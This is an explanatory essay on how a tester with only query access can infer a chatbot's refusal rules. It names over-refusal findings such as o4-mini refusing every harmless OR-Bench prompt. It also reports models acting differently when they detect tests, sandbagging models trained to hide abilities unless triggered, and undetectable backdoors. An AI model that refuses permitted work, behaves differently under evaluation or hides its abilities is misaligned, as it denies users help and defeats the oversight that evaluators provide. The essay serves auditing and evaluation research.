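In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125 and believes she is doing what she has always done. A sceptic suggests that until now she has been following a different rule, "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both rules. The sceptic asks whether anything about her, even her thoughts, settles which rule she meant, whereas a tester with only query access to a model has just its answers to go on.

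A chatbot's past refusals are just as ambiguous. Suppose it has refused every request to enter a building without consent, and none of those requests mentioned a lighthouse. Those refusals fit the rule "refuse without consent", but they also fit "refuse without consent, unless the building is a lighthouse". Asking about a lighthouse would distinguish the two rules, but the tester could write the same exception for windmills or any of the endless things nobody has asked about yet.

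A tester who searches for a rule after seeing the answers will also find some that fit by luck. A rule that assigned "refuse" or "help" to each prompt by coin flip would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten past answers. A tester who tried 1,000 such rules would have a 62% chance of finding at least one that matched all ten, but that rule would be right only half the time on new prompts. Testing on new prompts exposes these lucky fits because the tester can no longer adjust the rule to suit the answers.

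### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the tester draws 200 new prompts about entering buildings, and the consent rule predicts 188 of the answers correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to 96.5%. If all 200 prompts were questions in English about houses, the result does not show how the chatbot handles cars, email accounts or questions in Italian.

The score also depends on the mix of prompts. If the chatbot refused 180 of the 200, the rule "always refuse" would score 90% without mentioning consent.

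Labelling errors also lower the score. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes a program that detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". The program agreed with the majority of human labellers only 80% of the time. With its labels, a rule that the chatbot always followed would score about 80%.

An alternative explanation to the consent rule is that the chatbot refuses requests containing alarming words. Some models do seem to react to wording. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that Llama-3-8B refused to answer a harmless message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Another model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark but gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful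 answers (−0.03), although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4.

To separate the two rules, the tester needs prompts on which they make different predictions.

| Request | Consent rule | Alarming-word rule |
|---|---|---|
| How to break into a neighbour's house | Refuse | Refuse |
| How to break into one's own shed after losing the key | Help | Refuse |
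| How to visit a neighbour's living room while she is away, so that she never finds out | Refuse | Help |
| How to paint a shed | Help | Help |

Only the second and third requests help the tester choose. Suppose the two rules agree on 170 of the 200 prompts, and the consent rule is right on 24 of the other 30. If the rules were equally likely to be right on prompts where they disagree, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.14% of the time. The 170 prompts on which they agree don't help with this comparison, so a tester who mainly wants to choose between two rules should send mostly prompts on which they disagree.

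### Measuring repeatability

Some of the 12 wrong predictions may be due to random variation in the answers. Before scoring any rule, the tester should measure that variation by sending each prompt several times in fresh conversations.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, using different random seeds (numbers that set the software's random choices). A judge model labelled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received more than one label at temperature 0, and 12.6% to 23.6% did at temperature 1.

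These figures overstate how often the models switched between refusing and helping. When Larsen pooled all four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as refusal. The judge also sometimes labeled identical answers differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the judge's labels differed for nine of those prompts.

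Instability also varied by topic. Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt 20 times. At least 16 of those answers received the same label on all 15 self-harm prompts, but on only 11% of the 112 copyright prompts. A tester may therefore be able to tell whether refusals follow a rule on one topic but not on another.

Random variation in a model's answers does not rule out a fixed policy, because a policy assigns probabilities to answers. If a chatbot always has a 70% chance of refusing the question about the neighbour's door, asking it five times will produce both refusals and help 83% of the time.

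A rule can also allow for chance by predicting refusal rates. For example, the rule might be that the chatbot refuses 70% of the time whenever consent is missing. If two such requests, asked 100 times each, get 70 and 66 refusals, chance could easily explain the difference. If they get 70 and 40, the rule is wrong about at least one of them.

Variation in a chatbot's answers to the same prompt limits how well any yes-or-no rule can score. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer matched the most common label among five answers 90.3% of the time. A rule that predicted the most common label for every prompt would score only about 90% if the tester sent each prompt once. At temperature zero, the same rule would score 98.7%. A score of 94% could therefore be close to the best possible for one chatbot but leave real exceptions unexplained in another.

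### Changing one feature at a time

Rules make sharper predictions about pairs of prompts that differ in a single feature. For the consent rule, the tester could ask how to open a neighbour's door "because she asked me to" and then "without her knowing", keeping the rest of the wording identical. The rule predicts help for the first and refusal for the second. If the chatbot treats them differently over repeated attempts, the change of wording caused the difference, and the tester doesn't need to account for how common each kind of prompt is.

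Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tried this on Minerva-7B, a model trained on about as much Italian text as English. They wrote 124 pairs of requests about professional risks such as disclosing confidential information. Each pair had a risky request and a control with a few words changed to remove the risk.

| What the model did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Helped with both | 59 |
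| Refused both, treating the control as risky too | 20 |
| Refused both, but the control only for lack of information | 23 |
| Refused the risky request and helped with the control | 22 |
| Refused the control and helped with the risky request | 0 |

Only 22 pairs, or 18%, matched what a rule against risky requests would predict. The 59 pairs where the model helped with both prompts can't show what sets off a refusal, but they do count against any claim that the model refuses risky requests in general. The 20 cautious double refusals suggest that the model was reacting to something the two prompts shared, such as the topic. The other 23 double refusals came from badly built controls. For instance, the model declined one control because it didn't have access to a screenplay.

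The 22 pairs are still good evidence that the changed words mattered. Random variation would sometimes have made the model refuse the control and help with the risky request, but that never happened. If both directions were equally likely, all 22 differences would point the same way about once in two million studies. Davide and Collovà detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. A hand check of a sample found no mistakes, but they note that the search would miss a refusal in unusual words.

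The tester also needs pairs of prompts that should get the same treatment. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, describe models that accept one phrasing of a request and reject a close paraphrase. They argue that a model's overall rate of needless refusals can hide this inconsistency. If a model refuses a request containing "without her knowing" but helps when the phrase is "so that she doesn't find out", a rule about consent alone can't explain the difference. The tester can repeat both prompts to check whether the difference is chance and, if it isn't, look for a rule about wording.

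### Using published rules

A tester can start from a rule that the developer has published instead of guessing at one. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a program that turns developers' specifications into test prompts. It tested 16 models from six developers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles. In the main results, the same model answered the prompts and judged the answers, so a model that misread its specification could repeat the mistake when judging and still score well.

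Testers can't always predict from published principles whether a model will refuse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports on twelve models' responses to more than 300,000 scenarios in which principles conflict. The researchers found contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed most. For example, if a specification requires a chatbot both to respect property and to help people in danger, a tester can't derive from it how the chatbot should respond to a question about rescuing someone from a locked house. Such prompts belong in a separate count, because neither a refusal nor an answer would break the rule.

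### Asking the model for its rule

The tester could also ask the model what its rule is. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with four models and 45 categories of request. For each category, the model answered five questions about when it refuses, when it complies and whether the user's framing of the request matters. A judge model then sorted the stated rules into three kinds. An absolute rule has no exceptions, a conditional rule lists some, and an adaptive rule also depends on framing. The judge labeled an answer opaque if it was too vague to test.

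Mittal sent the models prompts from three benchmarks, in new conversations that didn't mention the stated rules. SORRY-Bench supplied 450 harmful prompts and 9,000 altered versions of them, such as translations and misspellings. XSTest contains safe and unsafe prompts, and OR-Bench has harmless prompts that look dangerous. The tests produced 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of answers that matched the prediction from the stated rule, averaged over categories.

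| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque answers | Consistency | Refused, original harmful prompts | Refused, altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

At face value, Llama and DeepSeek usually broke the rules they stated. For example, DeepSeek stated that it always refuses requests for religious proselytizing, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Refusals also fell on altered prompts. Since translations and misspellings should leave a request's meaning unchanged, this is strong evidence against any rule that depends only on meaning, regardless of what the models stated about themselves.

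The consistency scores are less reliable, partly because of the questionnaire's wording. The models were told to give "concrete, testable criteria" and warned that a test would follow. Mittal acknowledges that this may have led them to state more absolute rules than they otherwise would have. In a questionnaire about safety, the models may also have taken the label "religious proselytizing" to mean something worse than a cheerful post about Hinduism.

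The format of a questionnaire can also make a large difference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with the choices they made in detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two resulting rankings of values was about 0.2 when the model had to choose one of two values. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the questions about its values. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could give those answers in the dilemmas too. The study was about values in general, but it suggests that some of the gap Mittal found could come from the form of the questions.

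Another problem with Mittal's scoring is that it counts every SORRY-Bench prompt as one the model should refuse, whether the model's stated rule is absolute, conditional or adaptive. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on those prompts even if it had described a long list of exceptions. This matters for o4-mini, which had the highest consistency but also refused all of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. At least some of its refusals were blocks by Microsoft's Azure guardrails, which Mittal counted as refusals by the model. Its score also leaves out the 13 opaque categories, and falls from 0.800 to 0.568 if they are penalised.

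Mittal reports no violations on XSTest, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. Under that rule, a model that claims to refuse a whole category commits a violation if it answers a safe XSTest prompt in that category. Llama refused 36% of the XSTest prompts, or about 162 if all 450 in the standard set counted. Even if all those refusals were of safe prompts, Llama would still not have refused about 88 of the 250 safe prompts. Since Llama had absolute rules in 36 of 45 categories, some of those should have been violations. The lack of violations more likely means that the scoring left out the safe prompts than that the inconsistencies are confined to harmful prompts, which is what Mittal takes it to confirm.

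Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge that classified the stated rules, as external, although it was one of the four models under test. This seems to have had little effect on the classifications. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed on 156 of the 180, and 18 of the 24 disagreements concerned o4-mini.

### Asking the model to predict single refusals

A model may predict its own refusals well without being able to state a rule for them. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, showed four models 300 requests in several wordings. Each model predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation. Overall accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

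Those lower figures are less impressive than they look. If a model refuses only one of a request's three wordings, it can be right two times out of three by always predicting "help". GPT-5.2 was right 66% of the time on such requests.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. But three answers to a request can only produce a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A request with an even chance of refusal would land at 33% or 67% three-quarters of the time, and at 0% or 100% the rest of the time, when it would look perfectly consistent. Each request would have to be repeated more times to show how many are close to an even split.

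### When the rule depends on the conversation

A rule may also fail because it depends only on the latest request. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed other companies freely but repeatedly declined to assess its own developer, and refusals became more common as the conversation went on. Lee suggests that the accumulated conversation made the model more likely to refuse.

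The evidence that earlier turns increase refusals is very thin. Lee, the study's sole author, chose the conversation because it contained refusals that seemed to build on each other, then classified the replies. The questions also turned to sensitive subjects later in the conversation, and that alone could explain the increase. Lee doesn't claim that the pattern is general or that the conversation caused it.

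A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the same question at turn 5 of some conversations and turn 80 of others, with harmless chat in between. If the refusal rate differs, the rule must depend on the conversation's length. Varying the topic of the earlier turns would then show whether their content matters too. Neither result would show that the policy had changed, since earlier messages are part of its input.

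### Rules and contextual judgement

Instead of following a rule, the chatbot may weigh the circumstances of each request. The two explanations predict different answers when a request includes a circumstance that matters but that the rule doesn't mention. Suppose a user wants to get into a neighbour's house without permission because it smells of gas and a child is inside. A chatbot following the consent rule would refuse, but a person using judgement would help, probably by telling the user to call the emergency services first. The tester could compare this with a request in which the house smells of fresh paint. If only the gas changes the answer, the chatbot is responding to a reason that the rule doesn't include.

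The tester should check whether the reason changes the decision, since a model can discuss a reason and still refuse. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or that had a justified exception. One example was a housing policy that discriminates against families. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, even though they engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases. The refusal rate alone doesn't show that the reasons had no effect. If the models refused 95% of requests to get around fair rules, for example, the reasons would be having some effect, though not a large one. The study included control cases with fair rules, which allow this comparison.

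No set of answers can show that a chatbot uses judgement rather than a sufficiently detailed rule. Even if the gas does change the answer, someone who believes the chatbot follows a rule can add "unless a life is in danger". If the chatbot then refuses a user who is obviously joking about the gas, they can add another clause. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a rule with one line for each can reproduce any pattern of judgement that depends only on those features. Where the chatbot answers at random, the line can give a probability. Block's lookup machine goes further and stores a reply for every conversation.

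A tester can measure how long a rule has to be to predict refusals well. Suppose a one-line rule predicts 80% of answers to new prompts, a five-line rule 94% and a fifty-line rule 95%, and no rule could exceed 96% because the chatbot doesn't always answer the same prompt the same way. The five-line rule then captures nearly everything predictable about refusals in the range of prompts tested, and it is reasonable to call them rule-bound there. If the rule instead keeps doing badly on new batches of prompts, and each batch needs its own exceptions, the tester hasn't found a short rule. The chatbot may be using judgement, following a long rule or reacting to quirks of wording. Paraphrasing the prompts helps to detect the last of these, because judgement about a request shouldn't change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

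## Checking for behaviour that changes under test

A rule that predicts nearly all of a chatbot's answers to a tester may still fail to predict its answers to users. The model may behave differently when something in the prompts makes them look like a test, or the provider may give testers a different system from the one everyone else uses.

### Two policies with the same test results

Suppose one chatbot refuses the question about the neighbour's door 70% of the time, whether or not the message has typing errors. Another refuses it 70% of the time when the message has no typing errors, but only 10% of the time when it has some. The tester's messages never have typing errors, so the tester can't tell the two chatbots apart, however many messages they send.

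Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this under three assumptions.

- The tester observes the system on only a finite set of histories.
- The system's answers may depend on information that correlates with being tested.
- Two policies give every answer with the same probability on all the tested histories, but differ on others.

The theorem's conclusion is that the test cannot show which of the two policies the system follows. Santos-Grueiro proves this by calculating the probability of a transcript, which is the product of the probabilities of each message given the messages before it. The probabilities of the tester's messages depend only on the messages so far, so they are the same for both policies. The probabilities of the system's replies are the same by assumption. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both policies, and the tester's distinguishing advantage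 is zero.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two policies agree in every case the tester checks, the tester can't tell them apart, whether or not the system reacts to signs of testing. Evaluation awareness is one reason the assumption might hold even for a tester who sends thousands of varied prompts, because those prompts may all share a feature that users' prompts lack. But the theorem doesn't show that any real chatbot has such a policy, and Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces systems that behave differently in tests and in use.

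Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, the bridge over the lava always has blue railings, but in use it has them only half the time. The first agent avoids the lava whether or not there are railings. The second takes a safe path if there are railings and a risky shortcut if there aren't. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time. Nearly all the second agent's failures must have come from the half of cases without railings, where it failed about 97% of the time, so one test without railings would probably have exposed it.

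Another demonstration uses a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained to answer with one of two labels, "refuse" or "comply". The model labelled every new request "refuse" when the system prompt announced a test, and "comply" when it announced ordinary use. So a single model can follow both policies, but the demonstration doesn't show how often training produces such a model by accident.

The switch stopped working when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts. The model gave neither label in two-thirds of 2,880 attempts. It answered "refuse" in 32% of attempts when the reworded prompt announced a test and in 35% when it announced ordinary use. It answered "comply" only once. A tester who tried only the reworded prompts would have found almost no difference between the two conditions and missed a switch that worked perfectly with the original wording.

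### How far behaviour can change

A system can treat tests differently only to the extent that it can tell them from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro expresses this as a bound:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of answers differs between tests and use, so the refusal rate can't differ between the two by more than V. I is the amount of information in the system's input about whether it is being tested, measured in nats. Learning the result of a fair coin flip provides ln 2 nats, or about 0.693.

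The derivation has four steps.

1. Suppose half of all conversations are tests. The system can learn which kind it is in only from its input, so its answers can't contain more information about this than the input does. The information in the answers is therefore at most I.
2. Let P be the distribution of answers in tests, Q the distribution in use, and M the average of the two. The information in the answers equals the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.
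3. M lies halfway between P and Q, so each of them differs from M by V/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the divergence is at least twice the square of this difference. Each divergence is therefore at least 2(V/2)², which is V²/2.
4. The average of the two divergences is at least V²/2 and at most I, so V²/2 ≤ I, which gives the bound.

If I = 0.02 nats, V is at most √0.04, or 0.2, so a chatbot that refuses 70% of the time in tests refuses between 50% and 90% of the time in use.

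An input contains about that much information if the only sign of whether it is a test is a yes-or-no cue that is right 60% of the time, such as whether the question has multiple-choice answers. A system that refused whenever the cue suggested a test, and helped otherwise, would refuse 60% of the time in tests and 40% of the time in use. This difference of 0.2 is almost exactly the largest the bound allows.

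| How often the cue is right | Information (nats) | Bound on V | Largest difference possible with this cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The bound is no use once the information reaches 0.5 nats, because V can never exceed 1. A cue that is right about 95% of the time carries that much information.

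The input includes the request itself, so its subject matter is also information the model can respond to. If half the test prompts ask about nerve agents and almost no users do, refusal rates will differ between testing and ordinary use even for a chatbot that ignores every sign of testing. A tester who wants to measure evaluation awareness has to compare the same requests in both settings.

### Making tests resemble use

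Testers can guard against this by removing the differences between tests and ordinary use. If test inputs came from exactly the same source as users' inputs, including the system prompt and any other hidden text, the quantity I would be zero and behaviour could not differ on average. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, comes closest to this.

Even replayed conversations can look artificial. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has warned that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool results, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, but thinks its models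 may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

It is difficult to confirm that a test is realistic enough. If a program can tell test prompts from users' prompts, they differ in at least the features the program used. Even if the program fails, a better one might be able to tell them apart.

### How well models tell tests from use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this sorting. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

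The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

An AUROC of 0.89 means that a system could use the scores to behave very differently in the tests than in real use. If it refused whenever the score passed the best threshold, it would refuse at least 53 percentage points more often in the tests. At an AUROC of 0.76, the difference would be at least 31 points.

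The models may have distinguished test transcripts from real ones partly by subject matter. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats, while 44% of those from real use were agentic sessions, mostly coding. Calling every chat a test and every agentic session real would alone give an AUROC of 0.60.

A transcript's score also depended on which model wrote the replies in it. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the last few messages, but the effect remained even when they replaced nine. A tester who replays old conversations through a new model may therefore leave traces of the old model in the test.

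Scores from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study that used a different set of 1,000 transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic sessions. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on agentic sessions, so those tests must have been easy to recognise. All the models guessed "test" too often.

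These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. In an ordinary conversation nobody asks, and a model may show internal signs of recognising a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's activations clearly suggested awareness of testing in 6.8% of turns in a behavioural audit. In more than 95% of those turns, the model's output did not mention it. A tester who searches the replies for remarks such as "this looks like a test" could therefore miss most cases.

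### Whether the difference affects behaviour

The evidence that models act on such recognition is mixed. In 2025, evaluators found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's tests and then behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model remarked on being tested, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising artificial scenarios, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

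That experiment matters for the theorem because the relevant activations grew stronger during training even though Anthropic did not set out to train a model that behaves differently in tests. The effect may not be large in every model. Anthropic found hints of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Opus 4.8 but describes the effects on its behaviour as modest.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study, published in November 2026, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models heed warnings. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

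Hsu and Arnesen think that the models' beliefs about what the test was measuring mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. The scenarios that models misread may also have been harder, which could explain some of the difference. Hsu and Arnesen also warn that they could match tests with real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

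Other researchers have told models directly whether anyone is watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models, most of them older, faced everyday dilemmas under a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

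### Varying the cues through queries

That experiment needed only prompts and answers, and a tester can apply the same approach to refusals.

1. Choose requests that the chatbot should refuse and others that it should answer.
2. Write each one in a version that looks like a test and a version that looks like ordinary use. For example, the question about the neighbour's door could be item 14 in a numbered questionnaire, or it could follow a few casual messages about the neighbour.
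3. Write a third version that changes the wording of the first but still looks like a test.
4. Send all the versions in random order, with fresh conversations and blind grading, as in the comparison of accounts.

The third version shows how much ordinary rewording affects refusals. Suppose the chatbot refuses 70 of 100 questionnaire items, 68 of 100 reworded items and 50 of 100 casual messages. A gap at least as large as the one between 70 and 50 would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time, and rewording doesn't seem to explain it. The chatbot is then reacting to something about the casual setting. That may have nothing to do with testing, because the earlier messages could have made the user seem more trustworthy. A tester can check this by putting the same messages at the start of the questionnaire.

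Telling the chatbot "nobody is monitoring this conversation" is a less useful cue. Few real users would write that, so it may look like part of a test.

If all the versions get the same refusal rate, the tester has ruled out a large reaction to the cues that changed, but not to those that stayed the same. The tester may have sent every version from one account, through the developer interface, within an hour. A system that reacted to any of these cues would treat every version as a test. The tester can vary them too, but can't vary a cue that nobody has thought of, such as the exact wording that controlled the Llama model.

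### An auditing game with hidden abilities

UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well people can detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The other three were benign. A blue team had to identify the two sandbagging models.

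In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. It suspected all three benign models and missed one of the sandbaggers, which was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

The blue team relied mainly on black-box methods. It read transcripts for suspicious mistakes and tried many prompts to see whether any suddenly improved a model's performance. Neither method reliably separated the sandbaggers from the benign models, because benign models also made strange mistakes and improved with some prompts. The team put a 95% probability on one model sandbagging, but that model was a copy of the trusted model the team had received for comparison, padded to look larger. Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game encouraged exaggerated estimates.

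A tester with only query access would have had less information than the blue team, which had the models' weights. The blue team could also examine the models' activations, but it didn't trust the results enough to rely on them. In a second phase, the rules also allowed it to train the models, and it still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The game had few models and only one blue team, so it can't provide an error rate. Flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the score doesn't show that the blue team was worse than chance. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and the tasks tested hidden abilities, not refusals.

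The red team had also deliberately trained its models to avoid detection. A model that began sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch, especially if it discussed the plan in its written reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the tester's methods. The blue team did much better in an earlier practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three benign models. Black-box methods can therefore catch careless concealment, but the final game doesn't justify relying on them when someone has tried to defeat them.

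### When the provider treats testers differently

A provider can make a system behave differently under test even if no model in it reacts to signs of testing. The provider could route queries from an auditor's account to a more cautious model, or replace the model after the audit.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study the second case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). The replacement has to give the same answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could send them again, but its other answers may change. The auditor wants to measure demographic parity, which compares how often a model's answer is yes for two groups, such as women and men applying for loans.

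Suppose there are 1,000 possible applicants, 300 women and 700 men. The auditor asks about 30 of the women and 70 of the men, and the model approves half of each. If the provider can use a model that fits any data, it could then switch to one that gives the same answers for those 100 applicants but rejects the other 270 women and approves the other 630 men. The new model would approve 5% of women and 95% of men. The audit found no gap between the groups, but the gap afterwards could be as large as 90 percentage points in either direction.

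Measured as a number between −1 and 1, the gap could lie anywhere in a range of width 1.8. The theorem gives the width of this range as

2 − (s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. Here both shares are 0.1. Only the number of queries about each group matters, because the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the answer for another. No strategy for choosing applicants can therefore give a better guarantee than a random sample with the same number from each group. To narrow the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of both groups.

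A clever audit strategy can help if the auditor knows the provider uses a simpler kind of model, in which some answers constrain others. Godinot and colleagues tested this with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left the provider very little room to manipulate the audit. On a small dataset of 395 students, even simple models were hard to audit.

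They conclude that random sampling is also the best strategy for today's large models, which can memorise arbitrary answers to a modest number of questions and still do well on others. Their argument is weaker than the theorem. It gives a minimum width for the range but doesn't show that random sampling achieves that minimum, which is never above zero when the auditor asks about the same share of both groups.

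The theorem limits what an audit can guarantee about a later model, but a random sample can still measure the model that is answering now. If the auditor returns after the change and asks about 100 new women and 100 new men, the measured gap will usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true gap. This works only if the provider can't recognise the auditor's queries, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts, send the queries at unannounced times and choose new applicants each time.

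Repeated testing still won't find every change. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a changed model can be indistinguishable from the original to every efficient tester with query access. Their result concerns classifiers that a malicious developer has altered on purpose, and it relies on cryptography, as Srivastava's trapdoor does.

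Changes that aren't hidden by cryptography may be easy to find with the right prompts. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how many queries it takes to tell whether a remote service is running a trusted copy of GPT-2, an early language model. The altered versions included models that had been compressed, trained further or given hidden triggers. Detection depended more on what the tester sent than on how the model had changed. One service that switched between models passed every challenge made of repeated tokens, but a single challenge with mixed content exposed it. A model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary kind of challenge, but one query designed with the trigger in mind revealed it.

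A tester who has no idea what the trigger is can't design such a query. The paper also says that no statistical test can by itself rule out switching during an audit, and proposes adding cryptographic proof of which model produced each answer.

### How much the worst cases matter

These results mostly describe worst cases and don't show that such cases are common, so they may not matter to someone testing an ordinary chatbot. Santos-Grueiro assumes a policy that matches the safe one on every tested history. Godinot and colleagues' theorem allows the provider to use any function, and the undetectable changes require a developer who wants to deceive the tester.

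Less extreme versions do occur, and they don't require planning. Sonnet 4.5 behaved unusually well when it recognised a test, and the six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the test than in real use. Parikh's false Maverick shows that an endpoint can run a different model from the one it advertises, whatever the reason. Researchers found evidence of all these differences, and Parikh used only queries. A tester who varies the cues, uses several accounts and draws prompts from real conversations has a good chance of finding differences that nobody has tried to hide.

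The worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to hide a difference. If a regulator's audit decides whether a company may sell its chatbot, the company has a reason to treat auditors differently. It has no such reason with a hobbyist comparing chatbots at home. Suppose both the regulator and the hobbyist find that refusal rates differ by less than five percentage points between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use. The hobbyist can reasonably expect similar refusal rates in everyday use. The regulator can expect this only by assuming that the company could not recognise the auditors' queries, and should state that assumption with the result.

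## Extracting a surrogate model through queries

A tester can also use a system's answers to build a second model that behaves like that system. This is called model extraction, and the second model is called a surrogate. Most research on extraction comes from computer security, where an attacker wants to copy a company's model cheaply or find its weaknesses. A tester could use the same methods to get a copy whose weights they can inspect.

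### Three goals

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it agrees with the original model. Suppose a chatbot handles 90 of 100 test requests correctly and makes mistakes on the other ten, such as refusing to explain how to paint a door. A surrogate that handles all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. One that copies all the chatbot's answers, including the ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity.

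A tester who wants to know what the chatbot does needs fidelity rather than the accuracy that someone who wants a free substitute would need. Jagielski and colleagues treat functional equivalence as the limiting case of fidelity.

### Solving for a simple model

Some models are simple enough to recover exactly with a few equations. One is logistic regression, which turns d input numbers into a probability:

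p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b))).

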